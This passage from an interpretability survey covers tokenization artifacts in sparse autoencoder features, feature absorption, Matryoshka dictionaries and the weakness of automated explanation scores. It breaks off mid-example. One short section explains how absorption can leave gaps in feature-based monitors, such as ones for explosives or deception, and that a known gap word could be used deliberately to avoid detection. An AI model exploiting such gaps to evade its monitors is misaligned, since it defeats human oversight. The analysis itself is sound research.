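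The model has to predict different things after each half of a letter. After D8, it has to predict a second byte that completes the letter. After the second byte, it has to predict a new letter, a space or a punctuation mark, so the main Arabic feature promotes D8 and D9, which begin the next letter. A single feature for both halves would have to promote both kinds of token.

Some gaps in the main feature follow a unit of the language rather than bytes. In a random sample of text, the feature was inactive on five occurrences of "ال" ("al-"), the Arabic equivalent of "the", and another Arabic feature was active in exactly those places.

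Hebrew has a similar pair of features. Most Hebrew letters begin with the byte D7, and one feature is active on D7 and predicts the bytes that can complete a letter. The main Hebrew feature correlates with a simple test for Hebrew script at only 0.55, while the Arabic feature correlates with its own test at 0.74. Bricken and colleagues think that the D7 feature may account for some of what the main Hebrew feature misses.

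The tokenizer splits the Tamil character ண into two tokens, the first roughly identifying the script and the second identifying the character. In Tamil text, one feature is active on the first token and makes second tokens more likely, while another is active on the second and makes first tokens more likely, so the two features can keep alternating as the model writes.

Chinese is more complicated because common characters have their own tokens, while rarer ones are split into several. One feature is active only on the first part of a split character. The other is active both on complete characters and on the last part of split ones. Grouping these two cases makes sense for predicting the next token, because in both a character has just ended and a new one can begin, though a reader of Chinese probably wouldn't group them.

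### What "artifact" means here

Bricken and colleagues call the behaviour of the digit feature a likely "artifact of tokenization". In interpretability research, "artifact" often means something that the method produced and the model doesn't use. They looked for artifacts of that kind by randomly shuffling the weights of their trained model and training a dictionary on the result. They found many features for single tokens, such as "span" and "file", and others they couldn't make sense of, which were active on seemingly arbitrary parts of code or mathematical typesetting. The text and the dictionary training can evidently produce some features even when the model has learned nothing.

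The base64 digit feature's weaker support for digits comes from the model's own output weights, so the feature isn't an artifact of the autoencoder. In the tokens the model reads, digits seldom follow a single digit, and the model learned this. An artifact of tokenization is therefore a feature that the model uses to predict tokens, but that describes how the text is encoded rather than what it is about.

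Ablation can't identify such features, since removing them harms the model's predictions just as removing a feature for a subject would. A better test is whether a model given the same text split differently would still need the feature. If every character had its own token, the model would need no features for first bytes, and a digit in base64 would no longer make another digit less likely, but the model could still benefit from recognizing encoded text.

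### Word pieces among the strongest links

The features above come from a few contexts that are easy to check. Two one-layer models from Finke and colleagues, one trained on TinyStories and one on SimpleStories, allow a broader view. Each has about 8 million parameters and a bilinear MLP, which multiplies two linear functions of its input instead of applying a function such as ReLU. We can therefore calculate the strength of every link from a current token to a next token from the weights alone, without a dictionary.

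The result is a table of about 10 million pairs. Most of the values follow a bell curve, but a long tail of pairs have far stronger links. Finke and colleagues sorted the pairs in this tail into pieces of the same word, neighbouring words, and everything else. Pieces of the same word, such as "decor" and "ations", are common in both tails.

The models differ in the other groups. The TinyStories model has more links between whole words, probably because its training stories repeat the same phrases. "Once upon a time" appears in 59% of them, and the model's strongest link runs from the start-of-story marker to "once". The link from "once" to "upon" ranks 70th. Many other strong links come from stray non-ASCII characters in TinyStories. An encoding error typically turns a character such as a curly quotation mark into the same two or three odd symbols every time. A fixed sequence like this is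 easy to predict, which might explain why a rare error produced such strong links.

The strongest links in the TinyStories model thus come from at least three sources: the tokenizer, the stock phrases of the stories and a fault in the files. Only the links between pieces of a word depend directly on where the tokenizer cuts. A model that read single letters would still have to learn that "decor" can continue as "decorations", but it would spread that knowledge over six predictions, one for each remaining letter, and no single pair of tokens would stand out.

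The method leaves out attention, so it can only find relations between the current token and the next one. It can detect links that complete a word, which can be strong without any context, but not links that depend on the plot of a story. The finding that word pieces are common therefore applies only to the model's simplest connections, which are likely to matter less in models with more layers.

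### Arabic words in pieces

In *Tracing Multilingual Representations in LLMs with Cross-Layer Transcoders*, Harrasse, Draye and colleagues (2026) studied what happens in a deeper model when the tokenizer suits one language better than another. They trained small models on English, German, French, Arabic and Chinese. The main ones have 12 layers and about 178 million parameters. They found features with cross-layer transcoders, in which each feature helps predict the MLP outputs of its own layer and all later layers.

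They tried to make the tokenizer fair by training it on equal amounts of all five languages. It has 119,547 entries, and a comparison with tokenizers made for each language separately suggested that Arabic had received its share. Even so, it treats Arabic and English words very differently:

| Measure | Arabic | English |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens per word | 1.97 | 1.53 |
| Agreement between tokens and meaningful parts of words | 0.10 | 0.42 |
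| Fragments without a meaning of their own | 89% | 58% |

The tokenizer cuts "reading" into its stem and suffix, "read" and "ing". It cuts the Arabic "al-radar" ("the radar") into "al-r", "ad" and "ar", so the first token contains the article and one letter of the noun. Giving Arabic as much of the training text as English can't prevent this, because BPE merges whatever is frequent, and Arabic builds many words by changing the vowels and endings around a root.

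Splitting words into fragments affects the early features most. In layers 0 to 3, much of what the model does with Arabic text is put words back together, a process called detokenization that other models also perform. The tokenizer more often keeps English words whole or splits them into useful parts. When a word is kept whole, features in the first layer can already link it to words with the same meaning in other languages. A researcher who looked only at early layers might conclude that the model has concepts for English and spelling patterns for Arabic.

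The difference has largely disappeared by the middle layers, where features respond to equivalent content in several languages, including Arabic. This sharing is greatest in layers 5 and 6. However, languages whose words the tokenizer splits more often still have weaker connections from their tokens to the features needed for the answer, with a correlation of −0.82 between splitting and connection strength.

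A model trained on equal amounts of each language failed to correctly continue the Arabic equivalent of "Football, cycling, baseball are all", though it succeeded in the other languages. When Harrasse and colleagues amplified a group of features that promote words for sports, the model gave the right answer, so it had the features but the Arabic input had activated them too weakly.

It is less certain whether the cuts are to blame. The study used a single tokenizer, and Arabic differs from the other languages in script and grammar as well as in the number of tokens per word. Researchers also disagree about whether language models in general need tokens that match the meaningful parts of words. *When Tokenization is Secretly Output Supervision* (Baeumel, van Genabith and Ostermann, 2026) reviews this work and cites one group that found such matching helps in Spanish, while Arnett and Bergen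 found no evidence that a poor match explains why models do worse in some languages. Retraining the same models with a tokenizer that follows Arabic word structure would settle the question. If the early features for Arabic then resembled those for English, the tokenizer would be the cause.

### One token or three for a number

Numbers allow a cleaner comparison because everyone agrees on what their parts are. Llama 3's tokenizer encodes "347" as one token, while Gemma 2's splits it into three. To complete "347 + 231 =", Llama 3 therefore has to produce "578" in a single step, while Gemma 2 produces one digit at a time, starting with "5".

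Baeumel, Gurgurov and colleagues (2025), in *Modular Arithmetic*, searched both kinds of model for groups of MLP neurons that respond to the digits in one position. For instance, a neuron belongs to the units group if its activation reliably distinguishes addition problems whose numbers end in 7 and 1 from problems with other final digits. These groups are much larger than dictionary features. In Llama 3 8B, about 60% of the MLP neurons in a layer belong to one of them.

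To test the groups, the researchers replaced one group's activations with those from a different sum. Suppose the model is working on 347 + 231 = 578, and the units group receives its activations from 261 + 512 = 773. If this group controls only the last digit, the answer should change to 573. In Llama 3 8B, swapping the units group changed the units digit as expected and left the other digits alone in 51% of additions. The equivalent result occurred in 33% of additions for the tens group and 68.5% for the hundreds group. The model therefore handles the three digits at least partly separately, even though they are not separate tokens in its input or output.

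Gemma 2, which reads each digit separately, has the opposite arrangement. Just before it writes the first digit of the answer, 70% to 90% of the neurons in each later layer respond to the hundreds digit. A group for the tens digit exists in layers 28 to 31 and then shrinks drastically, perhaps because the model checks whether the tens produce a carry, and no group exists for the units digit. Gemma 2 thus has less internal structure for separate digits at this point, since it can compute the later digits in later steps.

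Llama 3 and Gemma 2 also differ in their training text and architecture. In *When Tokenization is Secretly Output Supervision*, Baeumel and colleagues removed these differences. They trained small four-layer models on nothing but three-digit addition, and varied separately how the models received the numbers and how they had to write the answer. Those that wrote single digits started with the units, so that no digit depended on a later one. After training, simple classifiers tried to read each digit of the answer from the activation at the equals sign:

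| Numbers in the question | Number in the answer | Correct answers | Digits the classifiers could read |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single digits | Single digits | 100% | The first to be written |
| Whole numbers | Single digits | 98.6% | The first to be written |
| Single digits | Whole number | 98.9% | All three |
| Whole numbers | Whole number | 85.3% | All three, the units less clearly |

The information the classifiers could extract depends on how the answer is split into tokens and hardly at all on how the question is split. This fits the base64 and Arabic cases, where the features also made sense as preparation for the next token. Token boundaries in the text a model has to produce may shape its features more than those in its input.

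In a second version of the experiment, however, the models wrote their digits in the usual order, with the hundreds first, so the first digit depended on any carry from the later digits. The classifiers' accuracy for the second digit rose from about 11% to 29% in the model that read single digits, and from 12% to 69% in the one that read whole numbers, where guessing would give 10%. A model can therefore represent part of a later token when the current one depends on it, as the short-lived tens group in Gemma 2 also suggests.

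Researchers can easily overlook these differences when they compare models. Baeumel and colleagues surveyed 120 recent papers on numerical reasoning and found that 11 mention how the models split numbers into tokens. Another 83 compare models that split numbers differently but don't mention the difference.

### Digits that the token hides

A sparse autoencoder can also recover part of a number when the tokenizer makes the whole number a single token. In *Successor Heads*, Gould, Ong and colleagues (2023) trained sparse autoencoders on the output of the first MLP in Pythia-1.4B, using only tokens that belong to an ordered series, such as numbers, months and days. In this model "32" and "172" are single tokens, and their positions in the vocabulary don't show that both end in 2. The autoencoders still found features shared by numbers with the same last digit. The feature for 2 is also present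 in "second", "twelve" and "February".

The model uses these features to count. An attention head in a later layer turns "fifth" into "sixth" and "Monday" into "Tuesday". When Gould and colleagues subtracted the feature for 5 from "fifth" and added the one for 7, the head favoured "eighth". Such edits worked in 89% of cases for the numbers 20 to 29 and 53% for months, if the new digit was larger than the old one. They didn't work for days of the week or letters.

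In Gemma 2, "32" ends in the token "2", so a single-token feature could represent the same last digit. Automated labels might then describe the Gemma feature as "the digit 2" and the Pythia feature as "numbers ending in 2". These labels make the Pythia feature sound like arithmetic and the Gemma feature like spelling, although the difference may come entirely from the tokenizers.

The repeating pattern alone doesn't show that a model represents last digits. *Convergent Evolution* (Fu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) found patterns that repeat every 2, 5 and 10 numbers in the embeddings of every language model it examined, and even in a simple count of how often each number occurs in text. It also tested whether a classifier could read a number's last digit from its embedding. On a scale where 0 is chance and 100 is perfect, the classifier scored 85 with embeddings from a transformer, the type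 of network behind current language models. It did no better than chance with embeddings from an LSTM, an older type of network, even though the LSTM was trained on the same text with the same tokenizer and had a stronger pattern.

Fu and colleagues replaced every number in the training text with a random one, drawn according to how often each number occurs. The transformer kept the pattern, but its classifier's accuracy fell to chance. The usable information about last digits therefore comes from how numbers appear alongside words and other numbers. A model can learn this information from ordinary text even when each number up to 999 is a single token.

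The tokenizer matters more when a model is trained only on addition. If the numbers are long enough to need several tokens of up to three digits, the model has to compute each token of the answer as a sum modulo 1,000. A classifier can then read the repeating structure from the embeddings. If every number fits into one token, the model can solve the task in several ways, and whether the structure appears depends on the optimizer, the algorithm that adjusts the weights during training.

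## Why does a feature for a general property skip some tokens?

A model's input doesn't show the letters in a token, just as it doesn't show the digits, so nothing in it indicates that " short" begins with S. Models still learn the first letters of most tokens from their training text, and dictionaries often have a feature that seems to mean "starts with S". In *A is for Absorption*, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) found that such features skip some of the tokens they should respond to. On " short", a feature for the word "short" is active instead, and it also carries the information about the first letter. Chanin and colleagues call this feature absorption, because the specific feature has taken over part of the general feature's role.

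### The first-letter task

Spelling is a good test case because anyone can check the right answer for every token. With a property like "legal language", people disagree about borderline cases, so a feature that skips a token might just match a different definition of the property.

Chanin and colleagues gave Gemma-2-2B a few solved examples, such as "tartan has the first letter: T", followed by a new word. The model usually names the first letter correctly, even for long tokens that it can't spell in full. They trained a linear probe for each letter on the activations at the new word. Each probe detects one direction in the activation. They then looked for the feature closest to each probe in the Gemma Scope dictionaries, which have about 16,000 or 65,000 features.

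Each feature's F1 score combines precision (the share of its activations that are correct) and recall (the share of the letter's tokens that activate it). A perfect score is 1. No dictionary's features scored as well as the probes, so the activations contain information about first letters that these features miss.

In one layer-3 dictionary, the main feature for S has an F1 of 0.81 but is inactive on " short", where a feature for variants of "short" is active instead. The "short" feature's direction has a cosine similarity of 0.12 with the probe for S, about a fifth of the main feature's. But the "short" feature is about five times as strong on " short" as the main feature is on other S words, so it adds about as much of the S direction as the main feature does on those words.

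Ablating the "short" feature made the model much less confident that the word starts with S. When Chanin and colleagues first removed the S direction from the feature, ablating what remained had no significant effect. The model therefore depends on the part of the feature that encodes the letter.

### Why sparsity rewards the gap

Paulo, Shabalin and Belrose (2025), in *Transcoders Beat Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability*, illustrate absorption with "starts with L" and "lion". Suppose the model represents these as two directions at right angles, and the activation at " lion" contains both with a strength of 1. To keep things simple, suppose that some rarer L word has only the L direction. A dictionary can rebuild both activations perfectly in two ways:

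| Token | Separate features | Penalty | With absorption | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rarer L word | "starts with L" at 1 | 1λ | "starts with L" at 1 | 1λ |
| " lion" | "starts with L" at 1, "lion" at 1 | 2λ | "lion" including L, at 1.41 | 1.41λ |

Absorption lowers the sparsity penalty by 0.59λ every time " lion" occurs and doesn't increase the reconstruction error, so training favours it. A combined feature for "the" in physics lowers the penalty by the same amount. With absorption, though, the general feature remains in the dictionary and still works on other L words, so it is easy to miss that it skips " lion".

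The L feature's encoder subtracts the "lion" direction from the L direction, so the feature's activation at " lion" is 1 − 1 = 0. Other L words don't contain the "lion" direction, so the feature still activates on them. The feature's decoder direction can still match the letter perfectly, so a researcher who examines only that direction won't notice the gap.

Chanin and colleagues proved a more general version. Let δ be the degree of absorption, from 0 (none) to 1 (full). Reconstruction is perfect for every δ, and the average sum of the strengths is:

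- p₁ × (2 − δ) + p₂

Here p₁ is the probability that both properties are present, and p₂ is the probability that only the general one is. If p₁ is 5% and p₂ is 20%, the sum falls from 0.30 without absorption to 0.25 with full absorption. (The proof lets directions have any length, so " lion" costs 1 instead of 1.41.)

A TopK dictionary has no sparsity penalty, but absorption instead allows another feature to be active. Chanin and colleagues found the same pattern when they trained a BatchTopK dictionary on artificial data.

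The saving is greatest when the specific property always implies the general one. In another artificial test, the specific property occurred without the general one 5% of the time. The general feature stayed active when both were present, but at about two thirds of its usual strength. Spelling has no such exceptions, since the token " lion" always starts with L. This makes it easy for a single-token feature to absorb any property that is fixed for its token.

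### How to detect it, and how common it is

A feature can miss a token for other reasons, so Chanin and colleagues counted only clear cases of absorption. For each letter, they followed these steps:

1. Find the feature that best identifies the letter, and add further features as long as each raises F1 by more than 0.03. For L, one dictionary has separate features for upper and lower case, which is feature splitting and not absorption.
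2. Collect tokens that the probe classifies correctly but that activate none of these features.
3. Estimate how much ablating each active feature would reduce the logit of the correct letter, compared with the average of the other letters.
4. Count the token as absorbed if one feature's effect exceeds the next largest by at least 1.0 and its direction has a cosine similarity above 0.025 with the probe.

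The absorption rate is the number of absorbed tokens divided by the number that the probe classifies correctly. It probably underestimates absorption, because it leaves out cases where several features absorb a token together or where the main feature is only weakened. The metric also works only up to layer 17 of Gemma-2-2B. By about layer 18, attention has copied the letter to the position where the model gives its answer, so ablating features at the word no longer affects that answer.

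Chanin and colleagues found absorption in every dictionary they tested, including hundreds for Gemma-2-2B and some they trained for Qwen2 0.5B and Llama 3.2 1B. Absorption was more common in wider dictionaries and in those with fewer active features per token, and its rate varied a lot between letters. The effect of width is consistent with Dooms and Wilhelm's finding that wider dictionaries give more tokens their own feature, since each of those features could absorb a letter.

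In *SAEBench*, Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025) extended the measure to include partial and shared absorption, and confirmed both trends in Gemma-2-2B using dictionaries of about 4,000 to 65,000 features. In *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*, Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues (2025) used SAEBench's test and found a high absorption rate, 0.49, in a BatchTopK dictionary with 65,536 features, about 40 of them active per token.

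Researchers can't fix this just by choosing a narrower or less sparse dictionary. A narrow dictionary can't hold many specific features. Allowing more active features per token improves recall but lowers precision, so the feature for words starting with S also responds to other words.

### Consequences for labels and monitors

The S feature doesn't activate on " short", but its strongest examples can't reveal this because they include only tokens on which the feature is active. Those examples are all words that start with S, so "words starting with S" looks like the right label. An explanation score might also miss the gap if the test text contains few of the skipped tokens. Finding the gap requires going through a list of S words and checking which ones don't activate the feature.

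Gaps like this matter more when a feature is used for monitoring. Suppose a monitor relies on a feature for explosives that misses 5% of relevant tokens. If the misses were random, the chance of missing all ten mentions of a device in a conversation would be less than one in a trillion. With absorption, the monitor could miss all ten mentions if they use the same word and that word has its own feature. Anyone who discovered the gap could also use that word deliberately to avoid detection.

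Chanin and colleagues raise the same concern about features for bias or deception, although they measured only spelling. Absorption could be less common for such features, because a single word seldom settles whether a statement is deceptive. But a more specific feature, such as one for a particular kind of lie, could still absorb part of a general deception feature.

Absorption also makes features less reliable for changing a model's behaviour. In another experiment, Chanin and colleagues turned off the feature for a word's first letter and turned on the one for a different letter. With the best dictionaries, the model often switched to the new letter. But its answer changed completely for some tokens and not at all for others, as expected if the letter information for some tokens is in a different feature.

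A linear probe may be a better monitor for a property with labelled examples, because its training doesn't reward skipping " short" to keep the number of active features low.

### How far the effect depends on the vocabulary

Absorption occurs in artificial data that contains no text, so it doesn't require a tokenizer. The saving in the " lion" example would be the same for any two properties where one implies the other.

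Features for properties other than spelling also skip tokens. Bussmann and colleagues trained dictionaries of different widths on a four-layer TinyStories model. In a dictionary with 300 features, one feature for female words is active on "she", "girl", "Lily" and "Sue". In one with 1,000 features, the corresponding feature skips "Lily" and "Sue", each of which has its own feature. Whether Lily is a girl's name has nothing to do with tokenization, but the features that replace the general one on these tokens respond to particular names.

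The vocabulary probably affects which words a general feature skips. The first-letter task uses only single-token words, so it doesn't test words that the tokenizer splits. A tokenizer with a smaller vocabulary might split " lion" into " l" and "ion". At " l", the model hasn't received the rest of the word, so no "lion" feature can absorb the L direction. At "ion", a feature for the whole word could form after detokenization and absorb the L direction if the model represents the first letter there. A smaller vocabulary might therefore move some gaps to later tokens and layers without removing them.

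The models in the VISTA series differ in vocabulary size, so a researcher could also use them to test this idea by checking whether the L feature skips the same words when they are single tokens in one model and split in another.

*Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) extends the first-letter test to families of related concepts in GPT-2. Zhang, Yuan and colleagues (2026) also study families in *HiPACE*, such as fruit with apple, banana and pear. However, they use "absorption" for nearly the opposite outcome, in which a shared "fruit" direction replaces the features for individual fruits. They show that this replacement gives a lower loss when the penalty per active feature is at least α²k/(k − 1), where k is the number of family members present at once and α is the size of the component that distinguishes each member.

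With α = 0.5, the threshold is 0.5 for two members and 0.33 for four. With one member, using the shared direction never lowers the loss, because it makes the reconstruction worse without reducing the number of active features. This limits what the formula can explain about a token like " apple", which names only one fruit. Zhang and colleagues artificially created activations with several members by adding the members together. They too used only words that are single tokens.

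### Designs meant to reduce absorption

Transcoders don't seem to help. Paulo and colleagues compared sparse autoencoders with skip transcoders, which add a direct linear path from input to output. The table gives the average absorption score across the layers they tested, where lower is better:

| Model | Layers | Sparse autoencoders | Skip transcoders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160M | 6 | 32% | 41% |
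| Gemma-2-2B | 4 | 30% | 31% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 8 | 45% | 46% |

Either method can score much higher than the other in a single layer, which the averages don't show. In layer 0 of the Llama model, the autoencoder scored 81% and the skip transcoder 5%, while in layer 14 the autoencoder scored 0.1% and the skip transcoder 52%. Paulo and colleagues hadn't expected an improvement, because training a transcoder changes what the dictionary has to predict but still rewards having few active features.

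Matryoshka sparse autoencoders, named after Russian nesting dolls, change that reward. Bussmann and colleagues trained one with 65,536 features in which the first 2,048 also had to rebuild the activation on their own, as did the first 6,144, 14,336 and 30,720. If "starts with L" is among the first 2,048 features and "lion" isn't, the smallest group can't rely on "lion" to supply the L direction. Leaving a gap at " lion" would therefore increase that group's error. With about 40 active features per token in layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, the results were:

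| Measure | BatchTopK | Matryoshka |
|---|---|---|
| Absorption rate | 0.49 | 0.05 |
| Features needed per first letter | 3 | 1 |
| Variance of the activations explained | 72% | 70% |
| Training time | baseline | about 50% longer |

In the TinyStories model, a Matryoshka dictionary with 25,000 features kept a general feature for female names that included "Lily" and "Sue", alongside separate features for each. Karvonen and colleagues found that absorption increased only slightly as Matryoshka dictionaries got wider, but clearly worsened in the other designs.

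The nested groups in a Matryoshka dictionary also make its features more likely to mix related properties together. *Feature Hedging* (Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso, 2025) showed that this mixing, which it calls hedging, happens when a dictionary has too few features. If there is room for "starts with L" but not for "lion", training can reduce the average error by adding a little of the "lion" direction to the L feature. The smallest group is effectively a narrow dictionary, so it hedges more.

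Hedging adds some of the "lion" direction to the L feature's encoder and absorption subtracts it, so the two can partly cancel out. Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso gave smaller groups less weight in the loss, with each group weighted about 0.75 times as much as the next larger one. With five groups, the smallest counts about a third as much as the full dictionary. This improved several scores compared with both ordinary and standard Matryoshka dictionaries, and absorption stayed low, but neither hedging nor absorption disappeared.

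One of the improved scores was targeted probe perturbation, which tests whether removing the features for one concept leaves other concepts intact. Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, later found that this score gets worse as a dictionary trains, and advised against using it. Chanin's audit didn't cover the absorption measure. Random variation is unlikely to explain a drop from 0.49 to 0.05, but it could easily explain the small differences between transcoders and autoencoders.

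According to *Beyond a Bag of Features* (2026), Gemma Scope 2, a major public release of dictionaries, now uses Matryoshka training for Gemma 3 models with 270 million to 27 billion parameters. Papers on newer designs, such as *Tree SAE* (2026), still measure absorption with the first-letter task. A low score therefore shows that a design keeps spelling features intact, but the design may not do the same for features that depend on context.

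## Does a high explanation score show more than a token pattern?

A label such as "the word 'market'" is easier to write and check than "misleading sales talk", so explanation scores tend to favour features that respond to particular tokens. This bias is strong enough that sparse autoencoders trained on networks with random weights, which have learned nothing, often score about as well as those trained on real language models.

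The way labels are written adds to the problem. Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023), in *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, gave the labelling model a list of tokens with an activation next to each, according to the research group EleutherAI. Newer procedures usually highlight the active tokens within a passage. In either format, a repeated word is easier to spot than a pattern that depends on the whole passage.

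### Networks with random weights

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, trained autoencoders on five versions of the Pythia models, which range from 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters:

| Version | Layers | Token embeddings | Does a token always get the same vector? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained | Learned | Learned | Yes |
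| Randomized, embeddings kept | Random | Learned | Yes |
| Randomized throughout | Random | Random | Yes |
| Step 0 | As they were before training | As they were before training | Yes |
| Control | Learned | New random vector at each occurrence | No |

For the two randomized versions, Heap and colleagues replaced each weight matrix with random numbers that have the same mean and variance as the trained weights. Step 0 is the model before training, and its weights can differ a lot in size from the trained ones. All five versions use the same tokenizer.

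Llama 3.1 70B wrote labels for 100 features from each autoencoder and then tested them by fuzzing, in which the judging model reads passages with some tokens highlighted and uses the label to decide whether the feature is active on those tokens. The score, called AUROC, is the probability that the judge ranks a correctly highlighted passage above an incorrectly highlighted one. Guessing gives 0.5, and a perfect judge gets 1.

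In Pythia-6.9B, the results for the trained model and the three random versions overlap, while the control is close to 0.5. Autoencoders trained on a billion tokens instead of 100 million gave similar results for the two model sizes tested, so a lack of training data doesn't explain the overlap.

Heap and colleagues also publish details of individual features, including the entropy of each feature's activation across tokens. An entropy of 0 means that all the activation in the top examples falls on a single vocabulary item, and higher values mean that it is spread over more of them. The table averages two features from each of eight layers of Pythia-6.9B, so each figure covers only eight features:

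| Version | Score, layers 0–12 | Score, layers 16–28 | Entropy, layers 0–12 | Entropy, layers 16–28 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained | 0.92 | 0.79 | 0.14 | 0.52 |
| Randomized, embeddings kept | 0.83 | 0.90 | 0.16 | 0.07 |
| Randomized throughout | 0.85 | 0.88 | 0.11 | 0.07 |
| Control | 0.51 | 0.47 | 0.56 | 0.52 |

In the later layers of this small sample, the random networks score higher than the trained one. Their features are also much more tied to single tokens, and this difference in entropy holds in the full results.

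A feature that responds to a single word can score higher than one that may reflect knowledge about a company. In layer 24 of the fully randomized model, a feature is active only on "vegetables", and its label, which names the word, scores 0.96. In layer 28 of the trained model, all five published examples for another feature mention Procter & Gamble, but its label instead describes fragments of words, prefixes and suffixes, and scores 0.71.

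Some high scores are hard to explain. One feature in the fully randomized model is active on the letters "cou", in words such as "couple" and the French "découvrir", but its label is "Polite expressions of gratitude" and its score is 0.95. The published examples may belong to a different feature, or the judge may have relied on the repeated letters instead of the label.

### Where the scores do differ

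The random versions of the smallest model, Pythia-70M, had relatively low scores, and the gap between trained and random versions narrowed as the models grew. This fits the earlier result from Bricken and colleagues, whose explanation scores clearly separated a trained one-layer model from a random one. Heap and colleagues suggest that larger autoencoders have more specific features, which are easier to label. Their autoencoders had 64 features for every number in the activation, so larger models had larger autoencoders.

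Karvonen, Wright and colleagues found that autoencoders recovered much more meaningful structure from models trained on chess games than from random ones. Heap and colleagues point out that concepts in language are often rare, like the words that express them, but useful chess concepts need not be rare. A fork, in which one piece attacks two others, also depends on the whole position, so no single token in a list of moves identifies it.

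### How token identity survives random layers

Heap and colleagues explain the main idea with a small calculation. Suppose that each activation x is a combination of a few directions:

- x = Dz

Here the columns of D are the directions, and z is a list of strengths, most of them zero. If a layer multiplies x by a random matrix W, the result is:

- Wx = (WD)z

The directions have changed from D to WD, but z is the same, so an autoencoder that can find the directions in D can usually find those in WD too.

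For example, let the vector for " cat" be (1, 0) and the vector for " dog" be (0, 1), and let W have the rows (2, −1) and (1, 1). The layer turns every " cat" into (2, 1) and every " dog" into (−1, 1). These vectors are meaningless, but each word always gets the same vector and the two vectors differ, which is enough for an autoencoder to learn a feature for each word.

A real layer also has functions such as ReLU, and attention adds information from earlier tokens. But a fixed function always gives the same output for the same input, and the residual stream still contains the current token's embedding, so the context acts mostly as noise around a vector that identifies that token.

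Random layers may make activations easier to describe with a few features. When Heap and colleagues passed word vectors through a small random network, autoencoders could rebuild the outputs with fewer active features than they needed for the inputs. Heap and colleagues do not settle whether random transformers mainly preserve the structure of their input or add to it.

The control removes this consistency. If " cat" gets a new random vector each time it occurs, no feature can activate consistently on it, and labels do no better than chance. But the control also feeds meaningless input to the trained layers, so it can't show what those layers would contribute on normal text.

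A random network has learned nothing about food, so its "vegetables" feature must come from the vocabulary, which has an entry for the word, and from the autoencoder's training text. Random networks could therefore be useful for studying tokenizers. If a researcher trained autoencoders on the same random layers with two different vocabularies, any systematic difference between the features would come from how the tokenizers split the text.

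### What similar averages leave open

Random networks can also get high average scores, so such scores don't show that an autoencoder has found anything the model learned. They also don't show that trained models contain only token features. In the later layers of the trained Pythia-6.9B, the sampled features are active on about as wide a spread of tokens as the control's features. But their labels score 0.79, compared with 0.47 for the control, so the labels must describe something that these different tokens have in common.

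The larger sample supports the same conclusion. In random networks, most features with high scores are active on only one or a few tokens. The trained model also has high-scoring features that are active on many different tokens. Heap and colleagues regard these as more complex features that only trained models have, but they describe entropy as only an indirect measure of how abstract a feature is. A feature for twenty spellings of one name would have high entropy without being abstract.

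Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, kept the trained model and randomized parts of the autoencoder instead. In one version, the decoder's directions start at random and must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with their starting values. On layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, this version's explanation score averaged 0.88, compared with 0.90 for a normal BatchTopK autoencoder.

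This is weaker evidence than it seems, because the restriction still allows a lot of learning. A direction with a similarity of 0.8 to its starting point can also have a similarity of 0.6 to a learned direction (0.8² + 0.6² = 1), and training can change the encoder freely. A stricter version fixes the encoder's random directions, so training can adjust only the thresholds and the decoder. About 30% of its features scored above 0.7. So even a random direction can give a feature that a language model can describe fairly well.

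The same problem affects image models. *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations* (2026) compared trained autoencoders with an untrained one, and the untrained one scored better on one common measure. However, measures that match features to concepts annotated in the images distinguished the trained autoencoders from the untrained one.

### Predicting activation from the token alone

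A more direct check measures how well the current token predicts a feature's activation without any label. The simplest method is a lookup table that stores the feature's average activation for each vocabulary item. If a feature averages 6.0 on " market" and 0.1 on " price", the table predicts those values every time the tokens appear, whatever the context. The correlation between these predictions and the real activations is on the same scale as the original explanation score. If a label scores 0.80 and the table scores 0.85, the label may still be accurate, but its score is no evidence that the feature depends on anything beyond the token.

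Bills and colleagues included this baseline in their 2023 study of GPT-2 XL's neurons. According to *Automated Interpretability*, a set of university class notes (Atkinson and Feucht, 2024), the study compared predictions from GPT-4's usual labels, the lookup table, and labels that GPT-4 wrote from the table's top entries. The scores were generally low and fell in later layers. Bills and colleagues also used token baselines to search for neurons with less obvious behaviour, and found some that respond to similes.

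*Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (Huang, Geiger and colleagues, 2023) used a token baseline to test whether labels identify the neurons that affect a model's output. For example, GPT-2 XL completes "The year after 2023 is" with "2024". If some neurons represent the year, replacing their activations with those from "The year after 2000 is" should change the answer to "2001".

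The researchers chose neurons by their GPT-4 labels, by how selectively they responded to the relevant tokens, or at random. On most tasks, neurons chosen by label changed the answer about as often as random ones. Neurons chosen by their response to tokens changed it far more often. The comparison somewhat favours the token method because it used activations on the test inputs themselves, but it shows that a feature that follows tokens can strongly affect the model's answers.

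### How the choice of test passages inflates scores

Huang and colleagues also examined 300 neurons whose labels scored at least 0.8. They wrote new sentences that fit each label and collected others on which the neuron was active. The neurons were active on only 64% of the examples that fit their labels, and the labels covered only 50% of the examples that activated the neurons. One neuron labelled "days of the week" was inactive on "Thursday".

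They trace the gap to the original test, which used five passages with the strongest activations and five random ones. Suppose a neuron responds only to "2000" but its label is "the years 2000 and 2001". The test can catch this error only if one of the five random passages contains "2001". If one passage in a thousand does, the chance is about 0.5%, and otherwise the wrong label can get a perfect score.

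Recent tests use more passages but often have the same weakness. Korznikov and colleagues had a model write each label from up to 15 of the strongest examples, then tested the label on 50 passages that activate the feature and 50 random ones that don't. Random passages seldom contain the feature's word, so the judge can classify most of them correctly by checking for the word, without distinguishing between its meanings.

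A hypothetical feature is active on 90% of the uses of " cell", whatever the meaning, and on nothing else. In the test text, 80% of all uses of the token are about biology and the rest are about phones, prisons or spreadsheets. The feature's strongest examples happen to come from biology papers, so it is labeled "biological cells". The same label is accurate for a second hypothetical feature, which is active on 90% of the biological uses and never on the others.

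With 50 activating passages and 50 random ones, the judge gets the following results:

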